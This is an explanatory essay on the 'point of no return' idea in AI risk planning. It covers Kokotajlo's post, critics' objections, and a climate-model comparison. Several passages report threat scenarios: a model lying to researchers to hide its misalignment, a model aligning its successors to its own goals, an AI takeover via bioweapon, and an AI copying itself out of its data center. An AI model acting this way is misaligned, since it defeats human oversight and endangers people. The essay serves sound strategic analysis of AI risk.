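# Objections to organizing AI strategy around a forecast point of no return

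## What a forecast point of no return is

In writing on the dangers of artificial intelligence, a point of no return is the time after which a particular group of people, with the resources they have, can no longer do much to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. A forecast point of no return is an estimate of when that time will come. Some people who work on AI risk use such an estimate to choose careers, research projects and campaigns. The more familiar date to plan around is the year advanced AI arrives, which can be years before or after the point of no return.

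An AI timeline is a probability forecast of when AI will reach a particular level of capability, and it means little unless that level is specified. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI, uses several milestones, including the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In spring 2026 the group reported that the median forecast of its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, meaning he thought the milestone about as likely to come before mid 2028 as after. Other forecasters forecast the arrival of transformative AI, which is AI capable enough to change civilization, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress.

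A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario with specific dates, describes how one might come about. The project presents the scenario as one of many possible futures, not as a recommendation. In it, a leading American company automates its own research, and its models' abilities grow faster than anyone's understanding of them. The early models lie to people without any larger plan. A later model has long-term goals of its own and sets about aligning its successors to itself. AI takeover, which everyone in this debate wants to prevent, means that AI systems hold decisive power over the world against human wishes.

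### Kokotajlo's post of October 2020

The usual reference for the idea is a short post by Kokotajlo on the web forum LessWrong and the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization. He later worked at OpenAI and left. He also co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes delaying superintelligence, or AI far beyond the best human minds.

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo defined the point of no return as "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". "We" refers to the people who work to lower AI risk, with whatever money, contacts and skill they have. Humanity might still have some way of saving itself after that group has lost that ability.

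The group loses influence, meaning how far its best available plan can raise the chance of a good outcome. If its best plan could raise that chance by four percentage points today, but by no more than half a point by 2032, its point of no return lies between now and 2032. The definition doesn't specify how large a loss counts, and a critic in the comments disputed whether anything so complicated has an identifiable date. Kokotajlo made clear in the comments that he measures the loss from the group's current influence, so a group that was far stronger five years ago has not passed its point of no return until it loses most of the influence it still has. The post also says that the group may lose influence over several years, and that the loss may already have begun.

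People who expect advanced AI soon tend to advise against career plans with a long lead time, meaning plans that take a long time to have their effect, because AI may take over first. Kokotajlo accepted the advice but corrected the reason for it: people may lose most of their influence before the takeover, so the plan has to have its effect by then. Suppose a student is considering a five-year doctorate and expects AI takeover in twelve years. Counting to the takeover, the degree leaves her seven years of useful work. If people like her will have lost most of their influence in six years, it leaves one. A commenter on the post applied the idea this way and argued against spending several years on credentials, which the commenter thought included most plans for graduate school.

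Kokotajlo later added a note to the forum copy of *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, saying that he had not distinguished AI-induced points of no return from those with other causes. Nuclear war or a pandemic, for example, could also end a group's influence. He wrote that a forecast about AI should concern only AI-induced points of no return, but that a decision such as whether to go to graduate school should also consider the others.

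Three short stories in the post show how it could be too late before any AI has taken power. In one, a developer has a superhuman AI agent and still keeps it contained, but nobody knows how to align it, or give it the aims its makers intend. Other developers are about to build their own versions, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. They will release misaligned systems that only other misaligned systems could oppose. The conquest itself might take years, but in Kokotajlo's judgment it is already too late to prevent it.

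Another story does not require a superhuman system. Weak AI programs, each good at a narrow range of tasks, have spread through the economy and begun to drive a gradual climb toward far more powerful AI. Their abilities improve much faster than the techniques for keeping them safe. They also make so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow AI development or keep AI out of positions of power. The people who saw the danger wish they had done more research earlier, or had built a political movement while the opposition was weaker. Later writers call this kind of loss a soft point of no return, because people could still turn the systems off but no longer want to.

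In the remaining story, AI is not yet very capable, except at persuading people. Ideological factions with more money and data than the safety community have better persuasion tools, and governments and AI companies are preoccupied with those factions' topics. Everything has become so partisan that people concerned about AI risk have no hope of being heard. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the people who work on AI risk have fallen apart as a community, or have become worse at seeking the truth and finding good plans. They can then no longer do anything about AI risk, even if the technology has become no more dangerous.

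Kokotajlo called the idea "obvious but underappreciated" and credited Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on existential risk. In a conversation with the Future of Life Institute, Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the range of futures still open to us. In the remark Kokotajlo quoted, Ord compared extinction and the irrevocable collapse of civilization with climate change, where the effects come long after the causes and the point of no return may pass well before the harm appears. Planning should therefore focus on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than the time of the event.

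### Three dates that can fall in different years

The point of no return, the arrival of transformative AI and a visible takeover can happen in several orders. The years in this table are invented, and only their order and spacing matter.

| What happens | Point of no return | Transformative AI arrives | Takeover becomes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tools ruin public reasoning before AI is good at much else | 2029 | 2034 | 2038 |
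| A developer contains a misaligned superhuman agent while rivals build their own | 2031 | 2031 | 2034 |
| The first transformative systems do as their makers intend, and a later one does not | 2036 | 2030 | 2037 |

In the persuasion case, a plan timed to take effect when transformative AI arrives would be five years late. In the case where the first systems behave well, someone who gave up when transformative AI arrived would miss six years in which they could still have helped.

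The scenario from the AI Futures Project is an example. AI reaches the level of human experts in early 2027 and automates AI research. Later that year, the company's researchers discover that their model has been lying to them about research that could expose its misalignment. The news leaks, causing an outcry, and the company must choose between racing on and returning to a less capable model. In the ending where it races on, superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. The American government spreads it through the military and among policymakers, and people who still oppose it lose credibility. The AI takes over openly only after a rapid build-up of robots, when it releases a bioweapon. If this story has a point of no return, it most naturally falls at the decision to race on, when the AI commands no army and the public can see only a company in the middle of a scandal.

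Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, a follow-up from December 2020, that economic growth is only loosely connected to what matters. Many forecasters tie their definitions to growth, which might make it seem a more objective way to set a date. Ajeya Cotra, for example, has described transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if everyone who could profit from it used it. Kokotajlo reasoned that faster growth would follow certain AI capabilities after some delay, while an AI-induced point of no return might follow different capabilities after a different delay. The two would arrive together only if both the capabilities and the delays happened to match, and he put the burden of proof on anyone who expects that.

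He also gave reasons why influence might be lost before AI speeds up the whole world economy. For that speedup, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and firms have to design and test products, build factories and displace established competitors. But one very capable system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to become the power behind a political faction. Even less could be needed if a faulty safety method produced a misaligned system. That system would only have to persuade the authorities that the method had worked and that those who call for more safeguards are paranoid, which plenty of respected people would already be telling them.

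Kokotajlo used European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and other societies could do little to change who would dominate the world. World economic growth picked up only around 1850. He warned against relying heavily on the analogy, and he granted that the point of no return might equally come at the same time as faster growth, or years after it. The argument is enough to show that growth is a poor indicator of when the point of no return arrives, but it gives no estimate of how large the error would be, or in which direction.

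These dates need not be single days, and the table would be more accurate with a span of years in every cell. *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* describes a route to transformative AI in which many narrow systems spread through the economy and gradually broaden, until some combination of them automates enough of science and technology. No single "master run" marks the moment. AI can also be capable of work long before it actually does it. *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the time between AI being able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. It gives a 25 percent chance that this gap is under three years and a 50 percent chance that it is under ten.

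### Three uses of the idea

People put the idea to different uses, and an objection that is fatal to one of them may leave another unharmed.

The most modest use of the idea is to remind people that help has to come early, because influence can run out well before any takeover. This use requires no date and hardly any definition. Ord's remark and most of the career advice are examples. Even the critic who disliked how Kokotajlo wrote about a "day" agreed that people have to act before an outcome to prevent it.

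The date of the point of no return can also be forecast, with a median and a spread, like the date of the Automated Coder milestone. Kokotajlo treated it this way when he wrote that AI timelines ought to be about the point of no return. He later defined the "crucial period" of AI development as the run-up to the first major potential point of no return, and proposed to judge the speed of AI progress by what that period would be like: whether smaller failures would come first and teach people something, how many projects would be near the front, and how alarmed everyone would be. The idea needs a more precise definition as a forecast than as a reminder, because two forecasters who name different years may disagree about the world, or they may have in mind different groups, different means, or different amounts of lost influence. Kokotajlo admitted that his definition of takeoff speed had no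 precise criteria, but he preferred it to a precise definition of something less important.

Finally, a movement can organize around the date, with many people fitting their budgets, hiring, campaigns and personal sacrifices to the same year. A January 2026 comment on a forum post about AI risk timelines links to Kokotajlo's post. According to the forum post's title, the year by which the chance reaches 10 percent "should be the headline (and deadline)", instead of the 50 percent year, and the 10 percent year was the current one. Kokotajlo's own post names no year and proposes no common deadline. When a reader asked about the political movement it mentions, Kokotajlo answered that a campaign to raise awareness might be the best way to convince governments and companies, but that starting political movements can easily do more harm than good. Unlike a private forecast, a public deadline may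 change what other people do, whether or not they have followed the reasoning behind it.

Critics have raised four objections to planning by such a date. The first is that nobody can define the point of no return or recognize it when it comes. The second is that the date breeds fatalism in people who think it has passed and false urgency in people who think it is near. The third is that one person, company or state could use the approaching date to excuse drastic action that affects everyone and that the others have not agreed to. The fourth is that a single date hides the fact that a student, a laboratory and a government may each lose their influence at a different time.

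## The case for planning by the date when influence runs out

People plan by the point of no return for several reasons, some of which justify far more than others. The simplest reason concerns lead time.

### What a late plan is worth

Suppose a project takes five years to have its effect and is worth nothing if it comes too late. Suppose also that AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving within those five years, and that the yearly chance stays the same until it arrives. Someone who treats AI's arrival as the deadline will expect the project to keep 80 percent of its value. But if influence ends two years before AI arrives, the project will be in time only if AI takes at least seven years to arrive, and the chance of that is about 73 percent.

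Let S(t) be the chance that AI has not arrived after t years. If the lead time is L and influence ends g years before arrival, the project keeps a share S(L + g) of its value, while a planner who counts to arrival would expect it to keep S(L). The forecasts in this table are illustrative, and the project takes five years in each.

| Forecast of AI's arrival | Value kept, counting to arrival | Value kept if influence ends two years earlier | Share lost to the correction |
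|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance every year, 20 percent within five years | 80% | 73% | 9% |
| Same chance every year, median four years away | 42% | 30% | 29% |
| Certain to come five to ten years from now, all dates equally likely | 100% | 60% | 40% |

The first two rows show why the correction matters most when timelines are short. A four-year median is not extreme among forecasters. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was only about two years away in spring 2026, though that milestone is well short of superintelligence. The research organization METR tracks how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The AI Futures Project explained in the same update that Kokotajlo had just shortened his median for the doubling time of this length, one of his main inputs, from 5.5 months to 4.

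If AI has the same chance of arriving every year, however, the two-year correction lowers every project's chance of finishing in time by the same proportion. With the four-year median, a one-year project's chance falls from 84 percent to 59 percent, which is also a loss of 29 percent. A student who preferred a five-year doctorate to a one-year job before making the correction should still prefer it afterwards. She has learned only that there is a 29 percent chance that her influence has already gone, and in that case her choice doesn't matter.

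The correction counts against slow projects in particular only if AI is unlikely to arrive right away but likely to arrive within some later span of years. Under the forecast in the last row, a one-year project loses nothing, while the five-year project loses 40 percent. People who think AI is a few years off, and almost certainly won't arrive right away, have roughly this kind of forecast. Toby Ord recommends planning for a broad spread of arrival dates, and the broader the spread, the less those two years matter.

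The argument also depends on influence ending before AI arrives, and Kokotajlo left the order open. If influence instead lasts two years beyond arrival, the five-year project keeps 59 percent of its value under the four-year median, and planners who use the arrival date as their deadline give up on slow work too soon. Nobody has measured the gap between the two dates. The argument is still a useful reminder that anyone choosing a career should ask when the work would stop being useful, but to rank plans, they need a forecast of the point of no return.

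Stuart Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks an earlier and less visible transition comes before people lose control of AI, as Gardels reported in July 2026 in *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*. It happens when the time left before the loss becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem, which is how to keep capable AI systems doing what people want. If the solution would take twelve years, nobody has started, and control will be lost in ten, the transition happened two years ago. Russell said most of the people he talks to think it has already happened.

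That is weak evidence, since he didn't name them and nobody knows either length of time. People could also reverse his condition by solving the problem faster or slowing AI down. That same month, Kokotajlo and five co-authors proposed slowing it down. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they want an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040, with a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Companies would be open about everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. A two-year delay would raise the five-year project in the table's second row from 30 percent back to 42.

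Kokotajlo admitted to Axios that the audience might not listen, but still thought it worth recommending what would actually be good. Someone who plans strictly by influence would first ask how likely the governments are to agree. But a forecast point of no return can at least be a reason to try to move the date, as well as to hurry.

### Signs that come too late

Planners also need a way to tell how much time they have left. The most public signs of AI progress, such as economic growth, may not appear until after the decisive choices have been made. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* responds to people who were reassured by slow growth. Some had told him that transformative AI must be at least five years away, because otherwise AI would already be adding noticeably to world output. Others said that anyone who saw a 50 percent chance of transformative AI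 by 2032 must also expect a good chance of 8 percent yearly growth by 2025.

In part of his reply, he considers two cases. If all the strategically important skills arrive together, AI goes quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything well, and economic growth speeds up only after the point of no return. If the skills arrive separately, those that win political or military struggles may come before or after those that speed up the economy, so growth might still give good warning.

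Economic growth might speed up only after influence has run out, for several reasons. Conquest can outpace economic change, as it did when Cortés took Mexico in two years. Governments in a cold war might keep the best AI research off the market. Regulation might hold back AI's economic use until the systems are powerful enough to get around it. AI research tools might improve so fast that a later one can do something decisive before an earlier one has raised growth.

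Kokotajlo also described a case that would mislead a forecaster who watches growth carefully. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, counts AI progress as slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. In Kokotajlo's example, a government takes over its country's major computing centers and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to neutralize its opponents but too expensive to change the economy much. Output then grows in the gradual way Christiano described, after it is too late to influence the outcome.

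A reader objected that world output is the wrong measure, since growth would speed up first in a few advanced countries. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo agreed that the output of those countries is a better measure, but thought that most of his points still held. He seems right about that. National figures would show a technology's effects sooner, before it had spread around the world, but they would not reveal secret research or an AI whose first important success is in politics.

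Even within one country the wait could be long. *My AI Opinions* gives a median estimate of ten years for AI to spread through knowledge work, allowing for release, regulation and training systems for particular jobs. It gives no figure for the slowest quarter of cases, because by then other changes would have made the question obsolete. Over ten years a great deal of influence could disappear unnoticed, but people could also use, study and regulate the systems while they are still spreading.

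Technical milestones can also come too late. When a critic of the post *AI Risk timelines* (2026) pressed Greg Colbourn, who wrote it and campaigns for a global pause in AI development, on what a forecast should measure, he thought the most relevant sign would be AI that does AI research as well as the best company researchers. But confirming that such a system exists might mean crossing the point of no return. Politicians may wait for an even later sign. Gardels reported that the chief executive of an AI company told Russell that governments won't intervene until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that the executive considered this the best case.

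The argument from late signs holds only if people can lose influence before AI becomes widespread in the economy. If they lose it mainly through economic dependence, growth might be a fair warning after all. Otherwise, slow growth should not reassure anyone. That supports the reminder to act early, and it is a reason for forecasters not to rely on growth as a warning. But it gives no reason to pick one year over another, because forecasters would see slow growth whether the point of no return was one year away or thirty.

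### Hard and soft points of no return

Gabriel Alfour's 2025 essay *AI Timelines and Points of no return* distinguishes between hard and soft points of no return. The hard one comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to stop humanity from turning them off. The soft one comes when people no longer want to turn them off, because the systems are too bound up with the economy, the military, geopolitics or even people's romantic relationships. He thinks the soft one is underrated, quite likely to come first, and about as hard to recover from.

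Influence might run out before people lose the power to turn an AI system off. The system would have to outwit or overpower people who were determined to turn it off, but it only has to be useful or well liked to make them reluctant to try. A reader of the essay gave a small example. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then brought the old model back for paying customers because people liked it, even though the company could have kept it off. Hospitals or armies that relied on a system would have much stronger reasons to object than those customers did.

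It is harder to show that a soft point of no return is permanent. The essay defines it by a lack of geopolitical will, and another reader objected that political will comes and goes. A government that won't restrict AI this year might do so after an election or a disaster. Alfour said he had worded the definition badly and had meant a situation in which everything is so captive that "there's not really any independent will to govern left". On this reading, the point is reached only when the officials, companies and voters who could order a shutdown depend on AI too heavily to form an independent view of it, which is a stronger condition than a majority liking AI.

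This answers the objection but weakens the claim about timing. Ordinary popularity could come long before AI can resist a shutdown, but it can fade. The capture of a whole society's institutions would be much harder to undo, but would probably take longer, and AI might learn to resist being turned off in the meantime. Alfour needs a form of dependence that comes early and lasts. Critical infrastructure is the most plausible candidate, since replacing it can take years even when everyone wants to.

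He also thinks that some smaller losses have already happened. In the past, he wrote, a single G20 country could conceivably have made it a priority to ban superintelligence on its own, but he finds that "quite unconceivable right now". The reader who had raised the objection about political will disagreed and described ways it could still happen. Whoever is right, this kind of loss is worth looking for. Campaigns for national and international bans need different allies, so anyone planning one has to know whether the national route is still open.

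The DitchAI campaign has set a date for something close to the hard point of no return. It runs a countdown to October 9, 2027, which it calls the date of "loss of control", meaning that an AI system could partly subvert its own data center or copy itself out, and people could regain control only by physically shutting everything down. The campaign took figures from a security forecast linked to *AI 2027* for the size of hacking task that AI will be able to do in August and December 2027, then calculated when AI would cross a threshold between them. Counting from the start of each month instead of the end would have made the date about a month earlier. The campaign also repeats the forecasters' warning that events could run about five times faster or slower.

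By this definition, people could still shut everything down on October 10. The soft point of no return depends on whether they would be willing to, which can't be inferred from a forecast of hacking ability. Alfour's distinction is therefore useful even though he names no year. It supports the reminder to act while turning systems off is still easy, and it gives forecasters two events to estimate, including a political one that they would miss if they tracked only what AI can do.

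### The year of 10 percent probability

A movement that wants a common date needs a further argument, which Colbourn offers in *AGI x-risk timelines* (2022). He argued that people should treat as their deadline the year by which artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a 10 percent chance of arriving, rather than the 50 percent year most of them were using. By AGI he means AI at about human level in nearly every kind of work. He thought planning around the median was a gamble with everyone's lives. Adapting an analogy from Russell, he said that if astronomers saw a 10 percent chance of aliens landing within 10 to 15 years, humanity would be doing far more than it is doing about AI.

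In 2022, his deadline was for solving alignment. By January 2026 he thought alignment could not be solved in time, and *AI Risk timelines* changed the deadline to one for a global treaty banning superintelligence. He also thought the 10 percent year had arrived. A combined forecast from three public forecasting sites gave a range of dates for AGI starting in 2027, with about a 10 percent chance that AGI would come sooner. He allowed that another forecast might put the 10 percent year in 2027, but thought this made the situation only slightly less urgent.

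It makes sense to plan for a date before the point at which influence has more likely than not run out, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. But the right date depends on the harm from acting too early as well as the harm from acting too late. If each year of being late does nine times as much harm as each year of being early, the best target is the year by which there is a 10 percent chance that influence has run out. If the two are equally harmful, the best target is the median year.

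Extinction could happen only once, so a planner should ask every year whether the benefit of waiting another year exceeds the expected harm. Suppose the benefit is one hundredth as large as the harm from a catastrophe, and AGI would have a 30 percent chance of causing one. Waiting then makes sense only while AGI has less than about a 3.3 percent chance of arriving in the coming year. High stakes are a reason to prepare earlier than the median, and perhaps to start at once, but this calculation gives no reason to choose the 10 percent year.

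Colbourn's replies suggest that the exact probability of AGI mattered less to him than the general urgency. In 2022 he wrote that there was a growing consensus that AGI had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within ten years. A commenter objected that the estimate he cited came from one person and covered fourteen years. Another commenter reported that a 2019 survey of experts put the chance at about 8 percent by 2032. In the comments on *AGI x-risk timelines*, Colbourn answered that even 6 or 7 percent within ten years would hardly change what he did.

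Another problem with the forecasts Colbourn used in 2026, a critic pointed out, is that one of the underlying questions counts a system as "weak AGI" if it passes a Turing test, does well on a reading puzzle and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game. None of these abilities is dangerous. Colbourn replied that a single system with all of them would be general enough to automate AI research, and that superintelligence would soon follow. The critic answered that a company could train one model on only those four tasks. Colbourn agreed, but said nobody seemed to be doing it. The chance of a dangerous system in 2026 may therefore be well below the chance that some system meets the forecast's conditions.

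Colbourn wrote in the comments on *AI Risk timelines* that "we would probably cross a point of no return not long after AGI", while Kokotajlo warned that it might come years before. If it comes two years before, a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2026 means a 10 percent chance that influence had already run out by 2024. A campaign for a treaty in 2026 would then be too late if AGI arrives by 2026, the possibility that set the deadline, and could help only if AGI arrives later.

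*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a research note on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates two questions that the 10 percent rule treats as one: how likely a given arrival date is, and how much difference extra effort would make if that date were correct. Some people think that effort goes further if AI comes soon, but according to the note, this argument misses major considerations on the other side. For example, if governments need at least three years to negotiate a treaty, pressing them to finish one this year does little if AGI arrives this year. It might still help a great deal if AGI arrives in 2030, because the talks would have started sooner.

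Colbourn is the only defender who argues that a whole movement should organize around a particular year. To justify that year, he needs a forecast of something dangerous, a comparison of the harm of being early with the harm of being late, and a reason to think the movement can achieve its aim in the time left. He also needs followers who understand that, if the 10 percent forecast is right, there is a 90 percent chance that the year will pass without AGI.

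## The objection that no such date can be defined

Colbourn tied his deadline to the arrival of a particular kind of AI system, which people could in principle observe. A group's loss of influence is harder to observe, and it may not be a single event. During LessWrong's yearly review of older posts, a critic of Kokotajlo's post argued that a point of no return has no date until someone says what the group could still do about the danger.

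### The falling ball

The critic accepted the advice to act early but objected that the post presented the point of no return as a fact about the world rather than about somebody's plans.

To show the difference, the critic described a one-kilogram ball in free fall. When does it become impossible to stop the ball from hitting the ground? The question has no answer until someone names the means of stopping it. Suppose the means is a net that can absorb 19.6 kg·m/s of momentum, which is mass times speed. The ball gains 9.8 kg·m/s every second, so this net fails after 2 seconds. A net that can absorb 49 kg·m/s fails after 5 seconds. (The critic described the net's limit as a force, but the arithmetic only works for momentum.)

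If the ball falls from 100 meters, it lands after about 4.5 seconds. Someone with the weak net is already too late when the ball has 80 meters left to fall, while someone with the strong net can catch the same ball at any point on the way down.

As the critic pointed out, nobody can use the date to decide how strong a net to buy, because the date depends on the net. Similarly, a planner can't use the point of no return to choose between safety research and a treaty campaign if each has a different date.

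The buyer can still work out how strong a net to buy, though. If the net can't be in place until 4 seconds into the fall, it has to absorb at least 39.2 kg·m/s. That calculation requires the ball's momentum at every moment, which a single date doesn't provide. Similarly, a planner choosing between AI projects would need to know how much each project could achieve from each possible starting date.

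### Influence that drains away

Another reader asked whether the post had already answered the critic, since its first sentence defines the date by what "we AI risk reducers" are able to do. The critic still expected influence in any real situation to be too complicated for a usefully identifiable point to exist, and thought that finding one would be a surprising discovery that needed explaining. A takeover would happen on a definite day, but the critic wrote that the answer to when it became too late "is not going to fit in a 64-bit timestamp", because it depends on what people might have done differently.

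If influence declines continuously, much of it may already be gone. The critic thought that someone with Kokotajlo's pessimism and short timelines should place most of the loss in the past. On this view, people lost some influence when OpenAI launched, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything in 1960 to work on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Another commenter suggested that if AI can't be aligned, the point of no return was 1837, when Charles Babbage could have kept quiet about his computing machine.

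Another comment reached the opposite extreme, that there is no point of no return, because people could always, in a sense, type in the source code of a friendly superintelligence. Together, the examples show why a definition must specify whose plans count and exclude plans that nobody in that group could find or carry out.

Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with the critic on the substance. He granted that the post might have implied an objective date, but said he had never believed in one. He pointed out that his definition is relative to a "we", which could even be a single person. The critic distrusted this defense and suspected that a writer who understood the problem well would have written a different post. Kokotajlo offered to label the single day "a clarifying toy model" if the post advanced in the review. He still doubted that a paragraph or two on the subject would have improved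 the post, because he thought most readers already knew that influence depends on who is planning.

Specifying who "we" are only partly answers the objection, because the date also depends on which actions the group considers. Two colleagues with the same money and contacts will arrive at different dates if one considers only technical research and the other also considers new laws.

Because Kokotajlo counts the loss from present influence, Babbage and the Greeks don't affect his date. But the date moves each time it is recalculated. Suppose a group's influence halves every three years, and the group defines the point of no return as losing 90 percent of its present influence. In 2026 it would put the date at about 2036. In 2030, starting from the influence it has then, it would put the date at about 2040. The date is always about ten years away, however little the group can still do. The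 group could fix this by always measuring from its influence in 2026, or by setting a minimum chance of success below which it will consider it too late to act.

### A definition that meets the objection

The second remedy leads to a definition that states everything the critic found missing. For a stated set of plans, the point of no return is the last time at which the best plan in the set, if started then, still gives at least probability q of a good outcome. Let A be the set of plans, and let p(a, t) be the chance of a good outcome if the group starts plan a at time t. Then:

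T(A, q) = the latest time t at which the highest p(a, t), among all plans a in A, is at least q.

If A contains only the weak net, the chance of catching the ball is 100 percent for 2 seconds and zero afterwards, so T is 2 seconds for any q above zero. Adding the strong net to A raises T to 5 seconds, as long as the ball is still in the air. The definition also works when the chance declines gradually, because T is then the time when the chance drops below q.

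The word "latest" matters because a group's chances could also improve. One commenter on the post observed that people who can't see the problem clearly today may know enough later to help. Suppose the best plan gives a 30 percent chance if it starts in 2027, 20 percent in 2028 and 35 percent in 2029. For a group with a q of 25 percent, 2028 is a bad year to start, but it is not past the point of no return, because the chance in 2029 is above q. Whether people do regain influence over AI after losing it is a separate question.

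The definition can also fail to measure influence. If AI has a 90 percent chance of turning out well whatever the group does, and q is 50 percent, the group's best plan will always have a chance of success above q. The group will never reach a point of no return, even though it has hardly any influence to begin with. A definition that measures influence would compare each plan with doing nothing and let q stand for the smallest improvement that would count. The two definitions give nearly the same date if doing nothing would almost certainly end in disaster.

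### Dates from a climate model

Climate researchers have already used a definition of this kind. *The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, 2018) calculates how late governments could start cutting emissions and still keep warming in 2100 below a stated limit with a stated probability. The researchers built a simple climate model that includes random variation, and fitted it to the average and spread of results from a large set of more detailed models. For each starting year, they ran the model many times up to 2100. If 90 out of 100 runs stayed below the limit, the probability of success was 90 percent.

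In the scenarios, emissions grow by 1 percent a year until governments act. A moderate policy then raises the share of renewable energy by 2 percentage points a year, and a fast policy raises it by 5. An extreme policy ends all emissions at once, which gives the latest physically possible date. Even the moderate policy is ambitious, since the renewable share rose only from 13.55 percent in 2005 to 14 percent in 2015.

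The dates below are the first starting years that are too late, without any large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air.

| Policy | Below 2°C with 67% probability | Below 2°C with 95% probability | Below 1.5°C with 67% probability | Below 1.5°C with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 2035 | 2022 | 2018 | Already too late in 2015 |
| Fast | 2045 | 2032 | 2027 | 2016 |
| Extreme | 2051 | 2038 | 2034 | 2022 |

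These dates all come from the same model, yet they differ by more than 35 years, as one would expect from the critic's example of the ball. But once someone has chosen a policy, a limit and a probability, there is only one date. Aengenheyster and colleagues also cite a 2013 calculation in which the 2°C limit becomes unachievable after 2017. It assumed a different policy, in which emissions fall by 5 percent a year, and did not account for chance. The 2017 and 2035 dates can therefore both be reasonable.

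The loss in the climate model is also continuous. Under the moderate policy, the chance of staying below 2°C falls below 95 percent if governments wait until 2022, 90 percent if they wait until 2026, 67 percent if they wait until 2035 and 50 percent if they wait until 2040. Nothing special happens to the climate in 2035, but the researchers could still calculate a date because they had chosen the probability in advance.

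They could also calculate how much time a stronger climate policy would add. Changing from the moderate policy to the fast one adds ten years. Accepting a one-third risk of exceeding the limit, rather than a one-tenth risk, adds seven to nine years. Removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air adds six to ten.

The dates still contain some error, but readers can see how large it is and where it comes from. When Aengenheyster and colleagues made small changes to the model's parameters, most moved the date by four years or less, but changing one parameter moved it by up to eight. That parameter scales up the warming effect of carbon dioxide to account for other greenhouse gases. The definition of "pre-industrial" also matters, since measuring warming from the eighteenth century brings one of the dates forward from 2022 to 2016.

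Henk Dijkstra, who worked on the study, said in the European Geosciences Union's *Deadline for climate action* that he hoped "having a deadline" would give politicians a greater sense of urgency. Those politicians could adopt the policies in the model. Most people who work on AI risk can't enact their preferred policies themselves, which makes it harder to decide what belongs in their set of plans.

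### The same calculation for AI

The probabilities in the next table are invented. Each is the chance of a good outcome if work starts in the year shown. The last two columns give the latest starting year that still meets each value of q.

| Plan | Start in 2027 | Start in 2028 | Start in 2029 | Latest start, q = 25% | Latest start, q = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research alone | 30% | 20% | 10% | 2027 | Before 2027, if ever |
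| Research and licensing of AI developers | 45% | 35% | 25% | 2029, if the decline continues | 2027 |
| Research, licensing and an international halt | 60% | 55% | 45% | 2029 or later | 2029 or later |

Two people could accept every probability in this table and still disagree about the date. Someone who considers only research, and wants at least a 40 percent chance, will think in 2027 that it is already too late. A colleague who includes an international halt will think there is time until at least 2029. People can also name the same year for different reasons, since 2027 is the date both for research alone with a q of 25 percent and for research and licensing with a q of 40 percent. If a survey recorded only the year, people using these two definitions would appear to agree.

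Action can still help after the date has passed. With research alone and a q of 40 percent, the point of no return has passed by 2027, but starting that year would still be three times as likely to succeed as starting in 2029.

The third plan is also misleading for anyone who can't bring about a halt. A researcher can only campaign for one. Suppose her campaign has a one-in-ten chance of success, and that she gets research and licensing if it fails. Starting in 2027 then gives a 46.5 percent chance of a good outcome, only slightly better than the 45 percent without the campaign. Starting in 2028 gives 37 percent. If q is 40 percent, her latest starting year is 2027, although the table gives 2029 or later for the halt itself. Government leaders who could agree to a halt would have a later date than she does, which is the basis of a separate objection.

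The critic's point about gradual loss also matters for accuracy, because the date is harder to estimate when influence declines more gradually. In the first two rows of the table, the chance of success falls by ten percentage points a year, so a ten-point error in estimating it shifts the date by one year. If the chance fell by only two points a year, the same error would shift the date by five years.

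If the chance instead fell from 60 percent to 5 percent within one year, people with very different values of q would name the same year. That would be the surprising discovery the critic had in mind. Kokotajlo's story about the contained superhuman agent comes close to this sudden drop, but in his story about weak AI spreading through the economy, the loss could take many years.

Someone who already has the table doesn't need the date T to choose among these plans and starting years. The third plan is the best in every year, and starting it in 2027 is better than waiting, whatever q is. The date is more useful for deciding how long preparations can take, or when a weaker plan is no longer acceptable. Kokotajlo himself later looked for a replacement for the concept in a 2022 post.

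### Ord's hikers

Toby Ord has defended the use of vague terms in forecasting with a story about hikers planning to climb a mountain that rises into the clouds. They take ropes because they expect poor visibility inside the cloud, and cameras because they expect a fine view above it. On the way up, the haze thickens so gradually that they can't tell when they have entered the cloud, but it was still sensible to plan for it. Ord admits that the idea of being in the cloud was much more useful on the ground than at the hazy edge.

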